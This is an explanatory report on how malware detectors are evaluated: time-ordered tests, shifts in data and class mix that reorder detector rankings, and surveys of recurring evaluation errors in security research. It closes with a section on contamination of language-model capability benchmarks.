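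Their method of dating apps may matter more. They used the date stored with the compiled code and excluded apps with impossible dates such as 1980, citing earlier work that found plausible stored dates more reliable than VirusTotal's first-seen dates. But newer development tools remove the stored date by default, so the apps in the later splits that still have a plausible date are not a random sample. This might be one reason for the high scores there.

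Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling method can leave out rare malware families. They could not correct for this because labelling the families of every malicious app in AndroZoo is impractical. They also did not test apps that attackers had altered to evade detection, and they consider greyware an open problem.

A cautious test can also make a detector look worse than it would be in use. Researchers often reserve the months just before the test period for choosing a detector's settings. In the experiments of Alam and colleagues, this left a six-month gap between the training apps and the test apps. Adding those six months to the training data once the settings were fixed raised average F1 on the newer collection without duplicates. The smallest gain was 8.3 points, for the random forest, and the largest was 20.9 points, for the hierarchical contrastive network. XGBoost rose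 from 47.3% to 59.5%. A company would normally train on its most recent labelled apps before releasing a detector, so the lower scores understate the performance it could expect.

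## Does the best detector on one test stay best on another?

A test can rank two detectors correctly even if neither detector's score matches its performance in use, and a correct ranking is enough for a company choosing between them. To work out how many analysts it needs to check alarms, however, a company has to estimate how well its detector will perform in use.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury and colleagues compared Drebin and MaMaDroid on four tests, using data with 10% malware. Random splits overstated both detectors' scores, but Drebin led on every test, by 0.08 in cross-validation and by 0.26 when the training apps came before the test apps. MaMaDroid led only when 90% of the apps were malware, and then on just two of the four tests.

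Someone who compared the original papers would have chosen MaMaDroid, which came last on the time-ordered test, behind DeepDrebin and Drebin. Cross-validation on the same apps suggested that DeepDrebin and Drebin were about equally good. Drebin led for the first few months of the time-ordered test, so a company that retrained often might reasonably have preferred Drebin.

A rough formula helps to separate the two uses of a test. Write the score of detector i on test t as

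S_it = d_t + q_i + e_it

Here d_t is how easy the test is for detectors in general, q_i is how good the detector is overall, and e_it is how well that detector suits that test. If only d_t changes from one test to the next, every score changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when e_it is as large as the differences in quality.

In the study by Tegegn and Rubin, the detectors' scores mostly rose and fell together across splits. All of them scored highest on the same split, and the choice of years affected the scores far more than the choice of detector. Yet each detector beat the others on some measure on at least one split, so a researcher who favoured one could find a clean, time-ordered test on which it came first.

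Comparing scores between papers is almost worthless, because a difference of ten points may come entirely from the apps each paper used. Of the 158 papers in the survey, 60% ran at least one existing detector for comparison. Another 5% compared their results with numbers copied from other papers, and 12% made no comparison.

### What can change between two tests

Distribution shift can affect different parts of a dataset. The joint distribution of an app's features x and its label y splits in two ways:

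P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

- **Changed inputs** (covariate shift): P(x) changes, but P(y | x) stays the same. For example, developers adopt new code libraries, so typical apps look different, but an app with given features is as likely to be malicious as before.
- **Changed class mix** (label shift): P(y) changes, but P(x | y) stays the same. An app store might remove half of its malicious apps without favouring any particular kind.
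- **Changed meaning of the label** (concept shift): P(y | x) changes. Antivirus companies might begin to flag an advertising library that they used to tolerate, so that identical apps go from harmless to malicious.

Real changes usually combine these. *McNdroid* compares the features of apps from each year with those from 2013 by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap). For features taken from call graphs, the average gap reached 0.14 by 2025. Harmless apps changed more than malware did, so criminals trying to avoid detection are not the only cause of drift.

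Tran, Said and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification*, tried to change the inputs while keeping the meaning of the labels. They started from MalNet-Tiny, whose call graphs fall into five classes, and built a new test with the same broad classes but different subtypes. For instance, they replaced adware from a group called airpush with adware from one called startapp. Classifiers with more than 94% accuracy on the original test lost up to 45% on the new one. Giving the classifiers information about the code inside each function helped more than training methods designed to cope with distribution shift. The original benchmark could not reveal this difference because its creators had removed that information.

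### How the class mix can reverse an order

A change in class mix is the easiest kind of shift to analyse. Let r be a detector's recall, a its false alarm rate and k the number of harmless apps for each malicious one. Then:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + ka)

F1 rises with recall r and falls with the false alarm rate a, so a detector that is better on both has the higher F1 at every mix of malware and benign apps. If each detector is better on one of the two, their ranking can depend on the mix, k.

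Song and colleagues tested PRAXIS, which uses a language model to judge an app's behaviour, with several models on apps from 2024 to 2026, half of them malware. With GPT-5.4-mini, it missed 8.1% of the malware and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the harmless apps. With GPT-5.2, it missed 20.0% and wrongly flagged 1.0%. GPT-5.4-mini had the higher F1, 91.0% against 88.3%. If only 10% of the apps were malware, the formula gives an F1 of about 67% for GPT-5.4-mini and 85% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 scores higher whenever malware makes up less than roughly 35% of the apps.

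A balanced test would thus have picked the wrong model for an app store. The ranking can reverse even if the apps themselves stay the same, and anyone who has both error rates for each detector can calculate the share of malware at which it does.

### The ImageNet retest

The best-known case of a ranking that held on a new test comes from image classification. Researchers had competed for years on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. To find out whether all that tuning had made the scores meaningless, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and retested dozens of published models.

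Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. ResNet-152, a large neural network, went from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the much older AlexNet went from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The newest models lost slightly less than the others, but they should have lost the most if researchers had merely fitted their models to the old images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, and again the better models lost less.

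Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the human judgments used to select photographs for the new test. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. So even a careful copy of a test can be unintentionally harder than the original, while the order of the models stays much the same.

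The ImageNet retest kept many things constant that change for malware. The categories and their proportions stayed the same, and nobody was altering images to evade the classifiers. The models also differed widely in quality, which makes their ranking more likely to hold. AlexNet and ResNet-152 were more than 20 points apart, while many Android papers report improvements of one or two.

Miller, Taori and colleagues later found, in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), that accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data rose together across many models and several kinds of shift, including shifts in satellite images and wildlife photographs. The relationship was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue samples from different hospitals. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which the two accuracies could move in opposite directions, and suggested that earlier studies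 had missed this because of the models they selected.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* that wrong labels and irrelevant features together can cause models that do better on one test to do worse on another. Android datasets often have both problems. When Chow and colleagues switched the markets that malware and goodware came from, all five detectors did worse than a program that flags every app as malware, which made their original ranking useless.

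Detectors may rank the same on two tests because both tests contain the same shortcut. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a test can reveal reliance on shortcuts only if the shortcuts stop working in it. On such a test, accuracy should not rise steadily with accuracy on familiar data, but on most of the popular domain generalization benchmarks it does.

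### Twelve years of Android apps

Two recent collections let researchers check detector rankings over a long period. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built *LAMDA*, which has 1,008,381 apps covering 12 years and uses the same kind of features as Drebin. *McNdroid* has fewer apps but more kinds of features, and its six models all trained on apps from 2013.

The table gives the results for Drebin-style features. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious app gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 50%. LightGBM is the same kind of method as XGBoost.

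| Model | F1, 2014 | F1, 2016–2017 | F1, 2018–2025 | AUC, 2014 | AUC, 2016–2017 | AUC, 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 | 98.4 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| XGBoost | 91.5 | 39.4 | 31.5 | 98.2 | 84.6 | 85.3 |
| Plain neural network | 90.6 | 43.1 | 28.2 | 97.4 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| Support vector machine | 90.0 | 43.9 | 33.3 | 97.1 | 73.9 | 79.8 |
| DetectBERT | 89.6 | 42.1 | 34.8 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 80.9 |
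| Transformer | 88.5 | 39.5 | 28.9 | 97.7 | 68.4 | 82.4 |

The F1 ranking changes completely between 2014 and 2016–2017. XGBoost falls from second place to last, and the support vector machine rises from fourth to first. These changes are weak evidence about the models, since the 2016–2017 F1 scores have standard deviations of about 30 points across years and random seeds. Some of that spread must come from differences between years that affect every model, so comparing models within each year might give steadier results.

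LightGBM and XGBoost have the two highest AUCs in all three periods. The F1 rankings probably differ partly because F1 depends on the alarm threshold as well as on how well a model orders the apps. If new malware gets lower scores, a model can still rank most of it above the harmless apps but raise few alarms. The AUC columns would then matter more to someone who could adjust the threshold, although AUC is a poor guide to performance at the very low false alarm rates that an app store needs.

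Rankings of updating methods were steadier, at least on these features. With 400 newly labelled apps a month, the hierarchical contrastive network of Chen, Ding and Wagner scored 95.9% in 2014, compared with 92.4% for CADE, another method for handling drift. In 2018–2025 the scores were 70.5% and 20.6%. The network stayed ahead, but the 2014 scores did not indicate that its lead would grow from 3.5 points to about 50. On features from running the apps, the ranking reversed, with CADE leading by three points in 2014 and trailing by 32 later.

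Combining all the kinds of features seems to help most in the later years. It raised LightGBM's F1 from 91.6% to 92.6% in 2014 and from 35.7% to 47.9% in 2018–2025. However, the higher figures come from whichever way of combining the features had the best test results for that model and period, which favours the combined models.

### When a simple model was missing from the test

A ranking can also mislead by leaving out strong methods. DetectBERT had beaten Drebin on a set of 158,803 apps by an F1 of 0.97 to 0.96. *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2025) added standard methods to the same comparison. A random forest and a nearest-neighbour method, which labels an app according to the most similar training apps, both scored 0.97. CatBoost, another method based on decision trees, scored 0.98 and needed far less computing time.

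CatBoost's margin of 0.01 is too small to show that it is the best detector. It used the 2,919 features that worked best in trials, and these seem to have been selected using the whole dataset, which would leak information from the test set. The split was also not ordered by time. The DetectBERT paper reported a time-ordered test as well but did not publish the split, so nobody could rerun it with the other methods. The comparison does show that DetectBERT's original win over two other detectors was little reason to prefer it to methods that need less computation. *R+R* reached a similar conclusion on time-ordered tests, where a carefully tuned XGBoost beat the neural networks once the duplicates were removed.

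### False alarms on unusual but harmless apps

Song and colleagues tested detectors on harmless apps that request many permissions, and all six detectors compared with PRAXIS flagged more than half of the apps. The researchers had ranked harmless apps by the number of dangerous permissions requested and kept the top 270 that their tools could analyse, each of which requests at least nine. A July 2026 report gave matching figures, saying that six malware scanners had flagged more than half of a varied set of harmless Google Play apps. The apps were varied in that they came from 49 store categories, but the result describes how the detectors treat security, backup and device-management tools, among others, and doesn't estimate how often they flag ordinary apps.

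The same detectors wrongly flagged between 3.3% and 31.0% of 300 harmless apps from 2024 to 2026 that were not chosen for having many permissions. Drebin wrongly flagged 3.3% of these apps, but 65.2% of the apps with many permissions.

The detectors' ranking also changed from one test to another. ForeDroid, which uses a language model to examine chains of calls, had the lowest F1 of the six on recent apps (56.9%) but the fewest false alarms on the apps with many permissions. It also missed 56% of the recent malware, so it may just flag fewer apps overall. Among the detectors that Song and colleagues trained themselves, MalScan led MaskDroid, a graph-based neural network, by 96.7% to 95.1% on apps from the training years, but MaskDroid led by 74.1% to 63.7% on recent apps. Drebin stayed first and MsDroid, another graph-based network, stayed last. The recent malware came from a different archive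 than the training malware, so time alone may not explain why MalScan and MaskDroid swapped places.

*Don't Trust Us* (2026) reports similar trouble with harmless apps that an earlier stage of its system had set aside as borderline. A sandbox, an isolated environment for observing a program, cleared only 32% of these apps when it ran them automatically and 22% when a person operated them. Such tests help find where a detector fails, but to estimate its overall false alarm rate, a company would need to know how common these apps are among those it receives.

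### From the sandbox to real computers

Sandboxes can also distort an evaluation when they supply the training data. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Windows detectors that judge programs by what they do while running. Researchers normally train and test these detectors on sandbox recordings and get results above 90%. On recordings from real users' computers, detectors trained on sandbox recordings scored only about 20%, while those trained on recordings from real computers scored about 50%.

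Programs can behave differently on a computer with real files and a real user, so a detector's inputs there can differ from those in a sandbox. Kaya and colleagues also found label errors and features that worked only in one setting. Their results matter when choosing which recordings to train on. A sandbox test cannot settle that choice, because it would make recordings from the same sandbox, which are cheaper and more convenient, look sufficient.

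### Which rankings carry over

The rankings that held up came from tests that used the same cases for every method. The gaps among the ImageNet models and between the two updating methods on Drebin-style features were also larger than the usual variation between tests, or became so. When detectors scored within a few points of each other, as in most of the Android comparisons, testing on data from different years was enough to change which one ranked first.

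The ranking of detectors seems to change less on a harder test of the same kind than on a test that breaks a shortcut, changes what the labels mean or takes its data from a different source. If only the proportion of malware changes, researchers can work out whether two detectors will keep their order from their false positive and false negative rates. The order holds if one detector is at least as good on both rates, or if the proportion stays on the same side of the point where the order reverses. Researchers can't calculate the effect of new malware in advance, so they have to measure it on data from several periods.

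Counting a detector's wins over several periods gives better evidence than one average, but the periods should not overlap too much. Neighbouring splits in the study by Tegegn and Rubin, for example, share many apps, so a detector might win five in a row because of the same two or three unusual years.

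## Why was the security field slow to correct its evaluations?

Security researchers already knew about several of these errors when the first machine learning detectors for Android appeared in 2012. The earliest warnings came from network intrusion detection, in which a program watches network traffic for signs of an attack.

### Two decades of warnings

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection. Attacks on a network are rare, as malware is in an app store, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

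In the same year, John McHugh criticised the tests of intrusion detectors that Lincoln Laboratory had run in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Chow and colleagues say artificial datasets like these failed because the way researchers made them left artefacts in the data. This is the problem of shortcuts, and it appeared in intrusion detection a decade before Android malware became a research topic.

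Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson extended the criticism to machine learning in 2010. They argued, for example, that real network traffic varies so much that an alarm threshold chosen in a laboratory may not work elsewhere. In 2012, Rossow and colleagues published guidelines for malware experiments, though not for machine learning in particular.

Researchers then applied these warnings to Android. In 2015, Allix and colleagues asked whether training datasets were still relevant and showed why the order of apps in time matters. A 2016 paper by the same group compared laboratory tests with tests closer to real use, including in their share of malware. Also in 2016, Miller and colleagues found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. *TESSERACT* came out as a preprint in 2018 and at a leading security conference in 2019. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* followed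 as a preprint in 2020 and at the same conference in 2022. In 2024, Arp, Quiring and colleagues published a shorter version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists in all fields.

It is hard to blame the delay on original developers defending their work, at least in the best-known cases, because some of the critics had built the systems they criticised. Daniel Arp and Konrad Rieck helped create Drebin and later used it to show that a detector can learn where an app came from. Three of the researchers behind *TESSERACT* also worked on the 2020 paper, which includes *TESSERACT* among the studies it checks for errors. Arp and two of those three then joined Chow and colleagues, who found that datasets built to the group's earlier rules still gave conflicting results.

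### Slow to discover or slow to adopt?

Security researchers recognized the need for time-ordered tests quickly but were slow to adopt them. Allix and colleagues published their warning three years after the first detectors and one year after Drebin. Only seven of the 158 detector papers that Tegegn and Rubin surveyed date from before 2015, so the warning was already available when nearly all of them came out.

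The reply is less convincing for the other errors. The comparison of malware from Google Play with malware from Chinese markets came in 2020, eight years after the first detectors. The principle behind the comparison was much older, but it had appeared in papers about network traffic.

Even researchers who followed the early advice about time could make other errors. Pendlebury and colleagues cite MaMaDroid as an example. Its developers tested it on apps newer than its training data, but the malware and benign apps came from different periods, and the share of malware was too high.

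### What researchers went on doing

Tegegn and Rubin searched 71 leading venues and narrowed the 1,446 papers they found to the 158 that propose a machine learning detector for Android. By their count, 111 of these were published in 2020 or later, after *TESSERACT*.

Many papers kept using old data. The Drebin malware, collected between 2010 and 2012, appears in 37% of the papers. MalGenome, a collection of only 1,260 malicious apps from 2010–2011, appears in 22%, and some papers use both. Reusing these collections also made it harder to correct the split, because a dataset that covers two years leaves little room for a time-ordered test. About a third of the papers drew on AndroZoo, but they chose their apps in different ways.

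Comparisons were also weak. While 60% of the papers ran at least one earlier detector for comparison, another 23% only tried different learning algorithms on their own features. Such a test can identify the best algorithm for those features, but not whether the new detector improves on earlier ones.

Chow and colleagues identified 42 datasets in 527 papers and checked each against their own five recommendations: date apps by their publication in the market, test on several periods, keep markets separate, set a low antivirus threshold and justify the sample size. Forty of the 42 datasets break at least three of these recommendations. In 33 cases the creators ignored what kind of date they were using, and researchers had tested only seven of the datasets on more than one split in time. Nobody had explained the size of their dataset.

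The 95% figure measures how far common practice is from the best current advice, which keeps changing, not the share of researchers who ignored the warnings. The recommendations were new when Chow and colleagues applied them, so nobody building a dataset in 2014 could have followed them. The two datasets that did best, meeting three of the five recommendations, came from *TESSERACT* and Transcendent, whose creators include several of the same critics.

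Neither survey measures how quickly time-ordered tests spread. Tegegn and Rubin recorded each paper's features, model, data and comparisons, but not how it split its apps. Chow and colleagues took time order for granted and did not include it in their five recommendations. The APIGraph and Transcendent datasets follow the *TESSERACT* rules, which suggests some adoption among specialists. However, of the eight earlier critical studies of Android detectors that Tegegn and Rubin list, two, published in 2021 and 2022, used only cross-validation. Cross-validation may have been reasonable for their questions, one of which was the effect of duplicates, but its use suggests that the random split was still the default.

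### Thirty papers from leading conferences

Arp, Quiring and colleagues carried out the most detailed check of research practice. They chose 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences, on subjects from malware to online scams, and checked each for ten kinds of error. Two reviewers read every paper independently, and a third settled disputes. If doubt remained, they chose the milder verdict, and they did not count an error that a paper had corrected or allowed for by narrowing its claims. Before discussion, the reviewers' agreement was 0.83 on a scale where anything above 0.8 is considered reliable.

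The table gives the share of papers in which each error was fully present, from the 2024 version.

| Error | What goes wrong | Fully present |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent real cases | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information unavailable in practice (leakage) | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system in practical conditions or discusses its limits there | 47% |
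| Inappropriate measures | The chosen score hides errors that matter in use | 33% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns shortcuts | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The paper has too few comparisons with other methods, or none | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The researchers ignore attacks on the model itself | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers choose settings with the help of the test data | 10% |
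| Base rate fallacy | The reading of the score ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |

With partial cases included, sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and data snooping 73%. Every paper had three or more of the ten errors, at least in part. The papers discussed only 22% of the instances of these errors.

The 30 papers are not a random sample. The reviewers chose them as representative examples of papers that use machine learning prominently, and such papers are often highly cited. The percentages therefore describe influential work at selective conferences and may not hold for the field as a whole. Some papers also left out details the reviewers needed, such as how the researchers had tuned their settings, so the 10% for biased parameter selection could be too low.

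### What the authors of those papers said

Arp, Quiring and colleagues then wrote to 135 authors from the 30 papers and got 49 replies, covering 13 papers. All 49 agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the errors. They named 2.77 errors on average, while the reviewers had found at least three in every paper.

The survey respondents were more willing to see errors in the field at large than in their own papers. Lab-only evaluation was called frequent in security papers by 92%, the base rate fallacy by 77%, and sampling bias and inappropriate measures by 69% each. When asked which errors are easy to avoid, 62% named inappropriate measures, 62% biased parameter selection, and 46% the base rate fallacy. They thought the other errors would take more effort to avoid, though 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

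People who reply to such a survey are probably more sympathetic to it than people who do not, and 46 of the 49 respondents had read the paper it asked about. Their agreement that the errors are widespread is therefore weak evidence about what they knew when they ran their own experiments.

### Did researchers not know?

One of two explanations Pendlebury and colleagues offered for the spread of these errors was that the possible sources of bias were not common knowledge. The evidence partly supports this. Most of the errors in the 30 papers went unmentioned, and the authors who replied to the survey mostly agreed that the field lacked awareness. But a researcher may also know about a weakness and leave it out, as Arp, Quiring and colleagues acknowledge.

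The field may also have been slow because the people who built most of the detectors were not reading papers from the conferences that published the warnings. *TESSERACT*, the 2020 paper, the guidelines of Rossow and colleagues and the critique by Sommer and Paxson all appeared at the four leading security conferences. Tegegn and Rubin counted 158 detector papers, and only five appeared there. The journal *Computers & Security* published 39, and others appeared in journals on expert systems and neural networks. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it cannot fully account for the delay, because the 30 papers with at least three errors each all came from those conferences.

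Knowing about the errors does not seem to be enough to prevent them. *TESSERACT* was one of the 30 papers, so it had at least three of the errors, even though its authors knew as much about biased tests as anyone.

The advice also conflicts in places, so even a careful newcomer has to choose which date to use for an app. Pendlebury and colleagues and, in 2026, Tegegn and Rubin ordered apps by the date stored with their compiled code, while Chow and colleagues say that researchers must use the market's publication date.

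Research on language models gives a rough test of whether later researchers learned from the warnings. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. It looked for nine errors, including old ones, such as leakage and shortcuts, and ones specific to language models, such as cutting off inputs too long for the model or naming a model without its version. Every paper had at least one of the nine, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances.

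The two reviews looked for different errors, so the difference between the earlier 22% and the later 15.7% doesn't show that candour has declined. Some of the errors are also hard to avoid. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so Evertz and colleagues marked leakage as "likely" when the test questions had been online before the model's training data ended. Researchers who use a commercial model can do little except admit the risk, which takes one sentence.

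### Honest scores next to old ones

The other explanation from Pendlebury and colleagues is that a time-ordered result cannot be compared with the headline scores of earlier papers. A new detector that scored 0.65 on a realistic test would look like a failure next to MaMaDroid's published 0.99, although MaMaDroid scored 0.32 when Pendlebury and colleagues ran it on a test of that kind. They designed AUT, their average of monthly scores, partly to give researchers a fairer number to compare.

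Incomparable scores are a plausible obstacle for a paper that copies numbers from earlier work, but only 5% of the surveyed papers did that. The 60% that ran an earlier detector themselves could have put both detectors through the same time-ordered test. The scores would have been lower but just as easy to compare. So incomparable scores can explain only part of the delay, unless researchers also worried about how low scores would look to reviewers.

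Research on side-channel attacks, which steal secrets by measuring physical effects of a computation, such as how long a processor takes to fetch data from memory, offers a close parallel. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, report that early papers demonstrated their attacks on naive versions of two encryption methods. Later papers kept repeating these demonstrations even though the weakness had long been known and patched, and they sometimes compared their results with raw numbers from older papers. The term "error rate" also has no fixed meaning in the field, because some researchers count only flipped bits and others also count lost and inserted ones.

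### Data, labels and code

The practical obstacles to a good test are well documented. AndroZoo took up more than 50 terabytes when Pendlebury and colleagues used it, and they could process only a sample. A researcher who waits for antivirus verdicts to settle is always working on malware at least a year old. Chow and colleagues add that VirusTotal limits how many files a user can look up.

The effort needed to avoid each error fits the pattern in the table fairly well. Two of the three errors that the authors named as easiest to avoid were fully present in only 10% of the papers, while sampling bias, which takes better data to fix, was present in 60%. The base rate fallacy, which researchers were warned about earliest, is among the rarest errors, although the authors believe it is common, perhaps because they were thinking of the field's weaker papers. But effort does not explain why researchers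 split their data at random. Sorting apps by date takes almost no work once a researcher has the dates, and so does calculating precision for a lower share of malware.

Missing code is the other documented obstacle. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the largest check, in which Olszewski and colleagues spent over eight person-years on 744 machine learning papers published at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 came with code or data. The team could run 46% of those, and 20% gave the published results. If both percentages refer to all 298, the team reproduced about 60 papers, or 8% of the 744.

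Android detectors were no easier to rerun, and age doesn't seem to be the reason. Tegegn and Rubin examined 25 with public code. Eight of the 15 from before 2023 ran without major repairs, but only two of the ten from 2023 or later did. The older ones may have run more often because other researchers kept using and repairing them. For example, Tegegn and Rubin ran someone else's reimplementation of MaMaDroid.

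Without working code, outsiders need much longer to find out that a score is inflated. But better code sharing alone would not have corrected the evaluations. Pendlebury and colleagues reproduced the original results of Drebin and MaMaDroid before showing that the tests behind them were unrealistic. Conferences now often have volunteers rerun a paper's code, but Heye and colleagues point out that this often misses flaws in the paper's method.

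They propose using a language model to flag likely errors from a paper's text. On the 30 papers that Arp, Quiring and colleagues had labelled, their tool detected seven of the ten errors with an F1 above 92%. Thirty papers is a very small sample for predicting how the tool would perform on new submissions.

### Rewards and feedback

Many researchers would probably say the real reason is that high scores are rewarded. A reviewer who sees 0.65 in one paper and 0.98 in another may prefer the second, and authors know it. The explanation is plausible, but none of these surveys can test it because they all cover published papers. Testing it would require the scores of rejected papers as well, or an experiment in which reviewers judge the same detector with two different evaluations. The most selective conferences have accepted papers full of low scores, including *TESSERACT*, but those papers were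 written to criticise evaluations, so they don't show how a new detector with a score of 0.65 would fare.

Tegegn and Rubin's results show that researchers can pick a clean test that favors their own detector, although there is less evidence that they do so deliberately. Fayolle and colleagues include "evaluation designed to highlight performances" in their list of flaws, but they cannot tell from a paper whether this was done on purpose.

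The remaining explanation is that academic detectors rarely have real users. A company whose detector let through most new malware would eventually hear about it from customers, whereas a researcher whose paper has been accepted usually gets no such feedback. The lack of contact is well documented. Nearly half of the 30 papers had only a laboratory evaluation with no discussion of its practical limits, and Chow and colleagues say that finding the true share of malware would require help from industry. This isolation may have slowed the correction of the tests, but that is a conjecture.

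*Chasing Shadows* gives weak evidence that researchers make fewer errors when their results are easy to check. Evertz and colleagues found that papers on detecting and repairing vulnerabilities had on average 23% to 28% of the nine errors they looked for, while papers on fuzzing and secure code generation had 15% to 18%. Fuzzing means feeding a program strange inputs until it crashes, and anybody can reproduce a crash. A vulnerability detector, like a malware detector, is scored on a labelled dataset. But secure code generation has no such simple check and did about as well as fuzzing, so the difference may have another cause.

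### Other branches of security

If the cause were specific to Android, such as its app markets or its dependence on VirusTotal, other branches of security should have better tests. Reviews like the one by Arp, Quiring and colleagues now cover several of those branches. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) covers the use of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to defend networks, evade detectors or find weaknesses in websites.

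| Subject | Papers | Published | Errors looked for | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning in security (Arp, Quiring and colleagues) | 30 | about 2010–2020 | 10 | at least 3 in every paper |
| Language models and security (Evertz and colleagues) | 72 | 2023–2024 | 9 | at least 1 in every paper |
| Reinforcement learning for security (McFadden and colleagues) | 66 | 2018–2025 | 11 | at least 2 in every paper, 5.8 on average |
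| Side-channel attacks (Fayolle and colleagues) | 83 | 2014–2024 | 19 | 5.72 on average |

The rows do not rank the four subjects, because each team wrote its own list of errors, and a team with a longer or stricter list will find more. The reviews are also not fully independent, since Arp, Quiring and Wressnegger worked on the first two and Pierazzi worked on the first and third. However, a separate group wrote the side-channel review, which mostly covers attacks on hardware, so similar problems arise in research where machine learning is not the focus.

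Side-channel researchers kept using the same shared tests for too long, much as Android researchers did with the Drebin dataset. Reinforcement learning researchers have few shared tests, and teams often have to build their own simulated network or website. According to McFadden and colleagues, only 27 of the 66 papers defined the simulation completely, so readers of the other 39 could not fully tell what the program had learned to do. Fayolle and colleagues add that old tests and results also survive because rebuilding someone else's attack for a fair comparison takes a lot of work and often gets little recognition.

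Intrusion detection researchers had been warned about flawed evaluations the longest, yet the flaws persisted. Arp, Quiring and colleagues re-examined Kitsune, a 2018 detector made of many small neural networks, on its developers' recording of an attack spreading through household devices. Kitsune caught 88% of the malicious traffic at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, while a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6%.

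## Do AI capability benchmarks fail in the same ways?

Unlike intrusion and malware detectors, which each do one job, large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do many. Developers compare these models on capability benchmarks, which are sets of automatically marked questions or tasks. For example, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming exercises. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right, and people read it as a measure of knowledge, mathematics or programming in general.

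Most of the errors in Android tests have a counterpart here.

| Android tests | Capability benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Test apps, or copies of them, leak into training | Benchmark questions or answers are in the model's training data |
| Apps change after training | Real work differs from the benchmark's tasks |
| Antivirus verdicts mislabel apps | Faulty marking rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones |
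| Detectors learn an app's market or age | The score depends on a different ability from the one the benchmark names |
| Gaps between detectors are smaller than the variation between tests | Leading models crowd together at the top of the scale |

### Contamination and the training cutoff

Contamination occurs when a language model's training data includes benchmark questions or answers. It is a form of leakage, closest to the type that Kapoor and Narayanan call duplicates, but it arises because developers gather training text from much of the public web, where people also post and discuss benchmarks. Outsiders rarely get to inspect that text, whereas an Android researcher splits one collection of apps and can check both parts.

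The equivalent of a time-ordered split is to test a model only on questions newer than its training data. Developers often state a training cutoff, the date at which that data ends. If t(q) is the date when question q or its answer became public, and c is the cutoff, the condition is:

t(q) > c

The stated cutoff is often the wrong value for c, and the release date is a safer choice. The stated cutoff usually describes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and developers may use newer data in the post-training that follows. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) gives an example. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a stated cutoff of January 2025, before the physics olympiad of July 2025, but the model came out in February 2026, so its post-training could have included the olympiad problems.

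*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, lists Nemotron 3 Ultra as having pre-training data up to September 2025 and post-training data up to May 2026. The reviewers found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's Qwen team.

### How researchers detect contamination

The older methods are indirect. Researchers check whether a model predicts the text of a test unusually well, or whether it can complete a question from its first half. They also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. Each result has other possible explanations, since the first half of a question gives clues to the rest and new questions may be harder.

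*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used a stricter method on four base models, which have been through pre-training only. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, though none of that text was in the input. An item counted as leaked only if the whole question, its options and the reference answer matched, apart from capitals and spacing.

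Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval this way, including a typo in one of the original problems. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, 0.8% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA. The researchers then recalculated the average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong.

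| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

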